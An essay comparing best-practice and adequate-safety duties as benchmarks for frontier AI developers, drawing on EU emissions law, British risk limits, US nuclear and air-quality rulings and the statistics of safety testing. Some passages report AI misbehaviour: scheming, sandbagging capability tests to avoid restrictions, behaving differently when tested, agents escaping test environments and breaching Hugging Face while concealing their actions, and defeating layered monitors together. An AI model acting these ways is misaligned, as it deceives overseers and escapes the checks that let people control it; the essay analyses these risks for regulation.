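# Best-Available Practice versus Adequate Safety as Benchmarks for Frontier AI Developers

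## Two ways to say how safe is safe enough

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do work such as writing text, writing software and operating a computer. These models could help people build weapons or break into computer systems, and they sometimes act against their developers' intentions, so lawmakers and developers have written rules for managing the risk. Such rules can follow either of two standards. A best-practice duty requires a developer to use the best safety measures available, however much risk remains. An adequate-safety duty requires the developer to reduce risk to an acceptable level, by whatever measures that takes, or else not to proceed.

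A developer can satisfy both duties with the same work as long as the best available measures are good enough. When no known measure is good enough, using the best available ones satisfies the duty to follow best practice but not the duty to be adequately safe.

Developers publish frontier safety frameworks that describe how they assess and manage severe risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Commitments typically take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice to make one of these weapons, the developer will add security and monitoring.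 Such a commitment could express either duty. The developer might promise to add the strongest safeguards it has, which is a promise about practice, or not to release the model until the risk is below a specified level, which is a promise about safety. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that frameworks typically describe the tolerable level of risk with words such as "acceptable", without conditions that would show whether a developer had met the standard.

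### A model of the two duties

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. If we fix the harm, say an accident that kills many people, only the likelihood varies, and we can write the risk as a probability per year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates inherent risk, the level before any safety measures, from residual risk, the level that remains once they are in place. We write R₀ for the inherent risk and R for the residual risk.

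Now take the set of safety measures available today. Each member of the set is a whole package: a way of training the model, filters on what it reads and writes, monitoring, security around the computers it runs on. Each package leaves some residual risk. Under a best-practice duty, the developer must choose the package with the smallest R. Under an adequate-safety duty, the developer must achieve

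R ≤ T,

where T is the risk limit, the level above which residual risk is not acceptable. If R is still above T with the best known package in use, the difference R − T is the shortfall.

A best-practice duty requires developers to use the best available safety measures but sets no limit on risk, whereas an adequate-safety duty sets a risk limit, T, that doesn't depend on which measures are available. If someone discovers a better method, the best-practice duty requires more, but the risk limit stays the same. A more dangerous system makes the limit harder to meet, but a best-practice duty requires nothing further of a developer who already uses the best package of measures.

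The model also needs a restriction that is easy to miss. The set of measures has to exclude "do not build the system". That option has a residual risk of zero, so if it counted as a safety measure, a best-practice duty would select it every time. A best-practice duty therefore takes it for granted that the activity goes ahead, and regulates how. (Laws narrow the set further, and not all in the same way: some count only measures in common use, others anything proven, or anything known.)

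### Three cases

The probabilities in the following cases are invented. In each case, the limit T is 1 in 10,000 a year. This figure has a precedent in nuclear safety. Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear regulator's rule that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Nobody has set such a limit for AI, and the cases would work as well with a different one.

| Case (invented figures) | Untreated risk per year | Share removed | Residual risk per year | Best-practice duty | Adequate-safety duty |
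|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Modest system, best measures | 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 1 in 20,000 | Met | Met |
| 2. More capable system, best measures | 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | Met | Failed tenfold |
| 3. Modest system, weak common practice | 1 in 2,000 | 40% | 3 in 10,000 | Depends on what "best" means | Failed threefold |

In case 1, the developer of a modest system starts with a risk of 1 in 2,000 and removes 90% of it. The remaining risk, 1 in 20,000, is half the limit, and the developer meets both duties. But best practice can be the stricter standard when the danger is small. To reach the limit, a developer has to remove at least 1 − T/R₀ of the risk, which here is 80%. A developer who stopped at 80% would satisfy an adequate-safety duty but breach a best-practice duty, because a better package was available.

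In case 2, a more capable system starts at a risk of 1 in 100. The best measures again remove 90% of it, which leaves 1 in 1,000. The developer has met the best-practice duty in full, yet the residual risk is ten times the limit, a shortfall of 9 in 10,000. Over ten years of operation, the residual risk adds up to about a 1 in 100 chance of an accident. To reach the limit, the measures would have to remove 99% of the untreated risk, which means cutting the residual risk by another factor of ten.

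In case 3 the system is as modest as in case 1, but developers commonly use a package that removes only 40% of the risk, leaving 3 in 10,000, three times the limit. A known method would remove 90%, but it costs more and few developers use it. Because the best known measures would bring the risk under the limit, there is no shortfall in the sense defined above. A developer that uses the common package has arguably met the best-practice duty if "best" means what the industry currently accepts as its best, but has breached it if "best" means the best that anyone knows how to do at a bearable cost.

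Cases 2 and 3 are easy to confuse by residual risk alone, because both systems are over the limit, but they need very different remedies. The developer with weak common practice can pay for the better method and carry on, so the only question is how much expense and delay the rules should make a developer bear. More effort with existing methods does not help the developer of the more capable system. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard procedure of risk management as a loop in which the developer assesses the risk, compares it with the limit, adds measures if the risk is too high, and assesses it again. If the measures run out before the risk is acceptable, the developer can only halt deployment or recall a system already in use.

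The developer has options short of abandoning the system for good. It can wait until somebody invents a better method, or lower the untreated risk by building something less capable or giving the system less access to the outside world. Society can also decide to tolerate a risk above 1 in 10,000. Every option except raising the limit means that this system does not go ahead as planned now, and a best-practice duty gives a developer no reason to ask whether it should stop.

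### Why highly capable AI may resemble case 2

Case 2 arises if the untreated risk grows with a system's capability while safety measures keep removing about the same share of it, even if safety methods don't get worse. Whether AI is heading that way depends on how well the measures work, and the evidence on that is limited.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A training method called deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is about the size of reduction in the invented cases, although these percentages measure scheming, not the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Somebody still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A rate just under 1% might be tolerable in a model that drafts letters but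 intolerable in one that runs thousands of tasks a day with access to critical computer systems.

Most measures have no such figure. Bengio and colleagues judge that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is limited, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to tell how far current practices reduce risk. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

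This ignorance affects both duties, though not equally. Testing whether R ≤ T requires an estimate of R. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) explains that this is hard to estimate because there is little historical evidence, the models change quickly, and their behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict their behaviour in use. A best-practice duty seems easier to apply because it requires only a ranking of measures, not an absolute number. For now, though, even the ranking is partly guesswork. Bengio and colleagues report that best practices for technical safeguards are not yet established, and that different developers apply different ones.

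Not knowing R is different from knowing that R exceeds T. The lack of assurance is compatible with all three cases, so it doesn't by itself show that capable AI belongs in case 2. Some of the further evidence for that claim concerns existing systems, and some is a projection.

The best-documented weakness of present systems is that determined users can get past their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected more than 60,000 attacks that made leading models break their developers' rules. Developers' own figures show that the success rate of prompt injection (planting instructions in material that the model reads) fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but was still relatively high. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model work in most situations, according to Ziosi and colleagues, but adversarial users can bring the knowledge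 back. These findings make it hard to believe that present safeguards remove 99% of the risk from a skilled attacker, though they do not establish how large that risk was to begin with.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A developer that relies on such tests could underestimate both the untreated risk and the residual risk, and believe it is in case 1.

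In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues were more reassuring about the current risk of loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with extreme effort or losses, if at all. They judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, particularly the ability to work autonomously for long periods. In the terms of the model, the untreated risk was low, so weak safeguards mattered less. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, for much the same reason. This reason stops applying as systems gain those capabilities. The report's judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, and later events have made part of that judgement out of date, as the incidents described below illustrate.

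Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to predict whether today's safeguards will protect against risks from more capable systems, and unclear whether current research on misalignment (models acquiring goals that conflict with people's intentions) will suffice. They cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. If this trend continues, a given measure would remove a smaller share of the risk as the untreated risk rises, and both changes would widen the shortfall.

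Developers mainly deal with imperfect safeguards by layering them, but this might fail if the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose that each of three safeguards misses 1 harmful action in 10. If they fail independently, only 1 harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. If whatever defeats one safeguard tends to defeat the others, the rate rises towards 1 in 10. An AI system that understood how its developers were watching it could get past several safeguards at once.

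Experts disagree about how seriously to take this. Some think AI will never develop the capabilities that loss of control would require, so the untreated risk will stay low. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, so the share of risk removed will stay high. Either group could be right, and case 1 would then still apply. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more pessimistic. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, said at the release that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Again, the lack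 of a guarantee does not demonstrate a shortfall.

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé mention agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google that also escaped their testing environments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's study of the Hugging Face breach. Bengio comments there that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system rather than a laboratory. People stopped the incident, so it was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term.

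The panel drew two lessons from the breach, which correspond closely to cases 3 and 2 respectively. The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Known methods existed, and a developer can be made to use them. The graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. It is unclear whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel kept this concern about future agents separate from its findings on the incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

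## How a best-practice duty selects its measures

To apply a law that requires the best available measures, somebody must decide whose practice to compare, whether a method that exists only in a laboratory counts as available, how much a measure may cost, and when to review the choice. European pollution law answers these questions in detail. The Industrial Emissions Directive (the European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2010) requires operators of large industrial sites, such as power stations and steel mills, to hold a permit and apply the "best available techniques". The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) heavily amended these rules, and member states had until 1 July 2026 to bring the changes into national law.

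### "Best", "available" and "techniques"

The European Union defines each word of "best available techniques" separately. "Techniques" covers both the technology and how people design, build, maintain, operate and decommission a plant, so good maintenance can qualify, as can a good filter. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate. A method that cleans the air but pollutes a river might therefore rank below one that cleans the air slightly less without polluting the river.

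A technique is "available" if it exists "on a scale which allows implementation in the relevant industrial sector", is technically and economically viable there, and is reasonably accessible to the operator. It doesn't have to be in use in the EU already, so a filter used only in Japanese power stations could count, but a promising laboratory result would not. Novel methods that have not yet been developed commercially are "emerging techniques", which operators have no general duty to adopt.

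This definition would settle case 3, the invented case in which common practice is weak. The better but more expensive package would count as available as long as the sector could afford it, and a developer could not defend itself by pointing to what other developers did.

The cost test in the definition applies to the sector, not the individual firm. When an authority writes the permit for a particular plant, it may grant a derogation, which allows higher emissions than the best techniques would achieve, if compliance would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. The disproportionate cost must result from the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics, so an operator does not qualify merely because it is short of money.

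### From techniques to permits

The European Commission finds out what the best techniques can do by organising an exchange of information among governments, the industries concerned, environmental groups and the EU's chemicals agency. They compare what existing plants emit, which techniques the plants use and what those techniques cost. The exchange produces a reference document for each industry. Its conclusions include the emission ranges that plants achieve in normal operation with the best techniques. A forum of governments, industry and environmental groups gives an opinion on the draft, and a committee of member states votes on the conclusions.

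Engineers supply the evidence about what is best, but governments have to agree to make it binding. The conclusions for large combustion plants, which burn fuel for power or heat, took six years to negotiate, according to *EU air pollution rules for Large Combustion Plants remain valid* by the EEB, a federation of environmental groups that took part in the talks. Poland then challenged the limits on nitrogen oxides, mercury and hydrogen chloride, with support from Hungary and Bulgaria. In *Poland v Commission* (2021), the EU General Court annulled the whole decision because of the voting procedure, and the European Commission had to adopt the same limits again.

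National or local authorities then turn the range into a limit for each plant. The permit limits how much the plant may emit but lets the operator choose the technique. Authorities could previously pick any point in the range, and they often picked the laxest end, which the European Union said jeopardised environmental protection. Under the amended rules, they must set the strictest limit the plant can achieve, after the operator has analysed whether the plant could reach the strict end of the range.

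EUTurbines, EUGINE and EUROMOT (2024), which are industry associations for makers of turbines and engines, stress that this doesn't always mean the lowest number in the range. That is a fair reading, because the number depends on the plant. The change is still substantial, since an operator that wants a laxer limit now has to show why it needs one. For plants that came under the Directive before August 2024, the new rule applies when the authority next updates their permits under newer conclusions or for certain other reasons, and by 1 September 2036 at the latest.

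Delays of this kind are built into the system. The Commission aims to review each reference document every eight years, and the exchange of information for one document may last up to four. Authorities then have four years after new conclusions are published to update permits and make sure that plants comply. A technique that becomes available just after one set of conclusions could therefore take about twelve years to affect every plant. The process took longer for combustion plants. Their 2006 reference document was revised in 2017, and the EU's almost 3,000 large plants had until 2021 to meet the revised standards (EEB, 2019).

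### Article 18

The provisions described so far set out a best-practice duty with detailed procedures. Article 18 adds a different kind of duty, based on environmental quality standards. These are requirements that the environment itself must meet, such as a maximum concentration of a pollutant in a town's air, and they don't depend on what any plant can do. If meeting such a standard takes more than the best available techniques can achieve, the authority must put additional measures in the permit.

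The preamble to the 2024 amendment suggests that those measures could be stricter emission limits, caps on the total load of pollution, or limits on the plant's operation or capacity. Even a plant that already uses the best techniques can always pollute less by running less. A best-practice duty normally leaves out the option of not going ahead. Article 18 allows a partial version of that option, but only when an outside standard requires it.

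It falls short of a complete adequate-safety duty because the additional measures reduce only the plant's own contribution to local pollution. Other sources, such as traffic, are left to other rules, so a town could still breach its air standard after every nearby plant had complied.

### Sulphur dioxide at Maritsa East 2

Maritsa East 2 is a state-owned coal power station in Bulgaria with a capacity of 1,620 megawatts. The sulphur in coal burns to form sulphur dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs. Power stations can remove most of the gas from their exhaust before it reaches the chimney.

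After the EU tightened its limits in 2017, this plant had to choose between removing 97% of its sulphur dioxide and removing slightly more. Bruno's *Air Pollution as a Whole* puts the cost at €20 million for 97% and €156 million for 98.32%. The extra €136 million would capture another 1.32% of the gas, reducing the share that escapes from 3% to 1.68%. The cheaper option therefore emits about 1.8 times as much sulphur dioxide.

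The Bulgarian authorities accepted the cost argument and, at the end of 2018, gave the plant an indefinite derogation to emit almost double the permitted amount, according to the environmental lawyers at ClientEarth in *EU Court ruling “watershed moment” for coal-heavy regions* (2023). Whether the cost was disproportionate depends on how one values health. A later ClientEarth release (2023) cites an estimate by the campaign group Sandbag that the plant's damage to health cost nearly €1 billion in 2016. Cleaner exhaust would have avoided only part of that sum, but even a modest part, repeated every year, would soon exceed €136 million.

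Environmental groups challenged the permit. A regional court dismissed their case in 2020 without examining the local air quality plan, and the dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 9 March 2023* (2023) relied on Article 18 to hold that an authority must refuse a derogation "capable of contributing" to a breach of air quality standards, a phrase quoted in SeeNews's *Bulgaria should not have granted TPP derogation from air pollution norms*. The cost to the operator does not override the standard. Climate Case Chart's *Association Za Zemiata For the Earth Access to Justice* records that the regional court revoked the permit decision in March 2024, more than six years after the EU adopted the limits, and that the case then went to appeal.

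### What the duty does well

The system is much simpler for an ordinary plant, where the operator seeks no derogation and no air standard is at stake. An inspector can compare measured emissions with the limit in the permit. The operator can't reasonably object that the limit is impossible to meet, because it is based on what plants already achieve at a cost the sector can bear. Competitors face similar demands.

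A best-practice duty also doesn't require anyone to estimate the total harm. Governments that cannot agree on how many people a power station makes ill, or on what a life is worth, may still agree on how much sulphur dioxide good equipment removes. At Maritsa East 2, questions about harm became unavoidable only because the operator wanted to do less than best practice and local air quality might have required more. This is probably the strongest argument for a best-practice duty when a regulator knows little about the size of a risk.

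### Where it goes wrong

A duty to use the best known method can discourage people from looking for a better one. The EU's own evaluation found the Directive "not dynamic enough" and too weak in its support for innovative technology. This is partly because the review cycle is slow. Caution is probably another reason, because an operator that installs a familiar technique can expect to comply, while one that tries something new risks missing its limit.

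The standard reply is to regulate the result and let operators choose the method, as the European Union already does. Authorities may also relax the usual limits for up to 30 months while an operator tests an emerging technique, and the 2024 amendment created a centre to gather information about innovations. These measures make experiments less risky but give operators who already comply little reason to try them.

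A successful experiment may even lead to stricter requirements for the operator. Suppose a plant finds a way to halve its emissions at moderate cost. Its results feed into the next review, the range tightens, and the plant must permanently keep up what it began voluntarily. A manager who expects this might not look for improvements, or might describe them as expensive and unsuited to other plants. Emissions are hard to hide because authorities must publish the monitoring results that permits require, but costs and untried ideas are easier to conceal.

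The Directive protects trade secrets in the exchange of information. Officials see confidential material only after signing non-disclosure agreements, and other participants normally receive it in anonymized form. These protections make it safer to reveal a method to the regulator, but firms can still fear that doing so will lead to a tighter limit. A stronger reason to expect disclosure is that some firms benefit from tighter limits. A company that sells cleaning equipment gains customers when the equipment becomes compulsory, and an operator that can meet a strict limit more cheaply than its rivals gains an advantage if the regulator imposes it on everyone. Firms are therefore likely to be most reluctant to reveal improvements that nobody can sell and that cost the innovator as much as anyone else.

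The comparison group may also be weak as a whole, so that even its best member isn't very good. Lenient permits keep the group weak, and the European Union concluded that limits at the lax end of the range discouraged frontrunners from using more effective techniques. Counting techniques from outside the EU helps, as does the duty to set the strictest achievable limit, but both remedies assume that someone has done better. If nobody has, comparing plants with one another won't reveal the problem, and the regulator needs a standard from outside the industry.

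### When the group is a handful of AI companies

Europe's emission ranges for combustion plants are based on almost 3,000 plants, so one operator has little influence over them. The comparison group for frontier AI would be about a dozen companies, so a single developer that adopts an expensive safeguard could change what counts as best practice for the others. This would give a safety-minded developer unusual power to raise the standard, but it would also give every developer a reason to hold back. If they all did so, even without an agreement, there would be no better practice to compare them with.

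Secrecy is also harder to manage. Removing a company's name from a description of its monitoring system won't hide much when only a few companies could have built it. Some details also have to stay secret because attackers could use them to get around the safeguards. Officials could see these details under non-disclosure agreements, as they do in the Directive's information exchange, but then outsiders could not check whether the official account of best practice was sound.

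It is also unclear which AI safety methods count as available. Many are months old, and their developers may have tried them on only a few models. On a strict reading of the Directive's definition, many of these would be emerging techniques, so the duty would require rather little. A looser reading would make developers adopt methods that might not work. A regulator also cannot assume that a method will keep working. Equipment that removes 97% of the sulphur dioxide this year can be expected to do the same next year if someone maintains it, but the next AI model may be able to get around a safeguard that worked on the last one.

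The European timetable would be too slow for frontier AI. Authorities have four years to bring permits up to date, which is roughly the time between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2026. Faster reviews would help, but they would leave less time to find out whether a method works.

I think the deepest difference is in measurement.

A European permit can let a plant's operator choose the technique because an instrument in the chimney shows whether it worked. This is harder with AI because models sometimes behave differently when they are being tested, and no instrument measures the chance of a catastrophe. Regulators could set limits for a few things that testers can count, such as how often attacks on a model's safeguards succeed. For everything else, they would have to name the methods developers must use, which is the kind of rule most likely to keep developers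 using the same methods after better ones appear.

AI also has no equivalent of the air quality standards that Article 18 depends on. The judges in the Maritsa East 2 case could put the standard ahead of the operator's costs because the EU had already decided how much sulphur dioxide in the air was acceptable. Before a similar clause could work for AI, someone would have to decide how much risk to the public is acceptable.

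## How an adequate-safety duty sets a limit and tests whether it is met

An adequate-safety duty requires someone to choose the limit, someone to estimate the risk, and a rule for what happens when the estimate is in doubt. In the standard procedure that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation chooses its criteria at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk. If a developer chose the limit after the analysis, it could adjust the limit to fit the result.

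### Britain's limits on the risk of death

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, has set numerical limits on risk. It published the first version of its framework, for nuclear power, in February 1988 and later extended it to every hazard it regulates. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. People put up with a tolerable risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that HSE usually requires no further reduction.

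| Risk | Level per year | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of an individual, worker or public | 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable below this |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |

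Three of these figures concern the chance that a particular person dies, so they would be a poor guide for a technology that could harm everyone at once. If everyone in a country of 70 million faced a yearly 1 in 10,000 risk of death, an average of 7,000 people would die each year. HSE has a separate limit for disasters because of this problem.

In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major-hazard sites and since withdrawn, the regulator HSE assumed that the tolerable frequency of a disaster falls in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that killed 5,000 people would then be intolerable above a frequency of 1 in 500,000 a year, and one that killed a million people above 1 in 100 million a year. HSE warns that its disaster limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, so these figures only illustrate how quickly such a limit tightens as the number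 of deaths rises.

HSE based its limits on existing judgments and practice rather than first principles. The disaster limit comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a group of industrial plants to be just tolerable after improvements. The limits for individuals reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. Most industries keep risks well below those limits, and HSE itself says that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000.

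Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers banning an activity when no control works well enough. For example, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because its physical properties made exposure very difficult to control. HSE describes such cases as relatively rare, partly because technology can now control most industrial risks.

### As low as reasonably practicable

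An operator whose risk is below the ceiling must still keep reducing it until the next reduction would be far too burdensome. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a personal-injury claim in which Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The mine owner may leave out a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

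Suppose that a measure costs C and that the harm it prevents is worth B in money. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the measure if C is less than B. Under the Edwards test, the operator must adopt it unless

C > k × B,

where k is greater than 1. No court has fixed k. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million and mentioned 10 as a suggested upper value for k. An operator at that upper value would have to spend up to £16.5 million on a measure that could be expected to save one life. HSE assumed that k rises with the risk, and that an operator in the unacceptable region must act almost regardless of cost.

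In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test, saying that it "places an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", according to the trade magazine SHP. HSE has kept the test, and the presumption in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"*, last updated in 2023, is still that the operator will adopt the measure.

This part of the British system closely resembles a best-practice duty. HSE expects operators to follow recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever they estimate the risk to be, and usually doesn't examine whether more is needed. If a new technology has no recognised good practice of its own, the operator must follow whatever existing practice is relevant and then compare the cost of each further measure with the risk it would remove. A stricter standard adopted by a few firms doesn't bind the rest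 until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. Under the same rule, an AI developer that paid for an expensive safeguard would not automatically raise the standard for its competitors.

The ceiling and the Edwards test each constrain the developer where the other does not. When the ceiling is easy to meet, as for the modest AI system in case 1, the Edwards test still requires the developer to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate. When the best known measures leave the risk too high, as in case 2, only the ceiling can stop the developer.

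### Limits set without regard to cost

American law separates the two parts more sharply. The Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule that generally let it order safety improvements at existing plants only if the benefits justified the costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court and won.

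Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, and then impose that level on every plant "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". It may also order improvements beyond that level, subject to as strict a cost-benefit test as it chooses. The NRC rewrote its rule in 1988 to exclude costs when it ensures, defines or redefines adequate protection, and the court upheld the revised rule in 1989.

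Adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, as Germany's constitutional court also accepted in its 1978 Kalkar ruling on a nuclear reactor. But a plant's usefulness has no bearing on whether its protection is adequate. The D.C. Circuit adopted the reasoning of a 1973 licensing decision, in which the regulator observed that people's need for a nuclear plant does not make it safer. HSE, by contrast, considers benefits, since people tolerate risks in the middle region of its framework to secure them. An AI regulator could take either approach. Under the American one, a model's value to medicine could justify spending more to make it safe, but could not count as evidence that it was safe.

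The same question about cost arose in air pollution law. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Industry groups argued that the EPA should consider the standards' cost, because closing factories impoverishes workers and poverty also damages health. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc* (2001), Justice Scalia, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, agreed that this could happen but held that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act. For example, one provision had let the EPA waive a deadline when sufficient controls were unavailable and a plant's continued operation was essential to public health or welfare.

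Scalia also pointed to a section of the Act that requires emission limits for new sources of pollution to reflect the "best system of emission reduction", taking cost into account. Congress had thus written both kinds of duty into one statute, and its explicit mention of cost in one section was a reason not to read cost into the other.

Ignoring cost makes the limit harder to choose. Some pollutants may do harm at any concentration above zero. If cost is irrelevant, it is hard to explain why the EPA should set limits above zero for them, as it historically has. Critics also ask how disproportionate a burden society is willing to bear for clean air, a question raised in Resources' *Clean Air Is the Sky the Limit*. The regulator has to use judgement, and outsiders can't easily tell whether cost influenced the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that much discretion, holding that Congress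 does not have to specify how much of a harm is too much when it tells an agency to regulate.

### How many tests it takes

Once there is a numerical limit, the simplest way to test a system against it is to run the system many times and count the failures. Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate, and suppose that each trial is independent and has the same chance of failure. A system that fails at exactly the rate p gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials that such a system would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

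(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the exact formula gives 29,956 trials, all without a failure. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs about 47,000 trials.

Even a system that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a system several times safer than the limit requires.

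The number of trials needed also depends on the unit of p. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, each trial is a year of operation, and the tester needs about 30,000 years of operation. If each trial is a single task and the system performs a million tasks a year, the failure rate per task must be about 1 in 10 billion to keep the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000. Showing that would take 30 billion trials.

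Nobody could run nuclear reactors for 30,000 years before licensing them, so engineers broke the problem into parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Suppose an accident requires both a pump and its backup to fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the accident happens 1 time in 10,000, and the tester needs about 300 trials of each part instead of 30,000 trials of the whole system.

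### Why AI tests break the assumptions

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Testers of AI models often write a few hundred scenarios and run many variations of each, but a model might handle all the variations of a scenario in the same way. If testers ran 100 variations of each of 300 scenarios, they would have 30,000 results but, in the worst case, only 300 independent trials. That would only be enough to show that the failure rate is below 1%, which is a hundred times the limit.

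The trials must also resemble real use. This is a reasonable aim for a pump, but a person attacking an AI model's safeguards searches for the rare input that works and then reuses it repeatedly, so a failure that occurs once in a billion random requests could occur in most of an attacker's requests. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test poses a different problem, because it can pass any number of trials, so adding more doesn't help.

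Testers also have to notice failures. According to Jackson and colleagues, large language models can fail in ways that hide the error, so a count of zero failures may only mean that testers missed them. Results also go out of date, because updating the model or connecting it to new tools changes the system and makes the old trials weaker evidence.

Breaking the problem into parts does not easily solve it. The nuclear method works best when engineers can list the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues consider the method a poor fit for language models, which have opaque decision logic and operate in open-ended environments.

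### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that developers set numerical limits on acceptable risk, defined by likelihood and severity. Because these risks are hard to estimate reliably, the paper recommends basing individual decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and using the risk limits to help set those thresholds.

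Developers can test a capability far more easily than a risk, for example by asking a model to find software flaws and counting how many it finds. But a capability threshold limits risk reliably only if the assumptions that connect the capability to harm are sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year try to build a certain weapon and that a model raises each one's chance of success to 1 in a million. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 people try, the risk rises to about 1 in 1,000, even though the model's capability is the same.

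Jackson and colleagues deny that capability tests measure risk. The tests can show whether a model can do something, but not how likely or severe the harm would be, or whether the safeguards are in proportion to it. Many thresholds are also vague. "Meaningful uplift" for makers of biological weapons, for example, is a genuine concern, but the phrase is too imprecise to enforce consistently. If a capability threshold has no risk limit behind it, developers can use it to decide when to do more but not to judge how much is enough.

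### Safety cases and risk models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industrial regulators already use them. HSE ranks a duty to prepare a safety case as stricter than a duty to notify the regulator of a hazard, but less strict than licensing. In a safety case, an AI developer might argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, or that monitoring would catch any attempt in time. Safety cases suit an adequate-safety duty because the developer has to defend a conclusion about safety, not just list the measures it has taken.

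A safety case can still be incomplete, because it may deal convincingly with nine routes to a disaster and miss a tenth that nobody thought of. Jackson and colleagues note that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk or estimate likelihoods, and suggest that quantitative risk models could supply some of the missing evidence.

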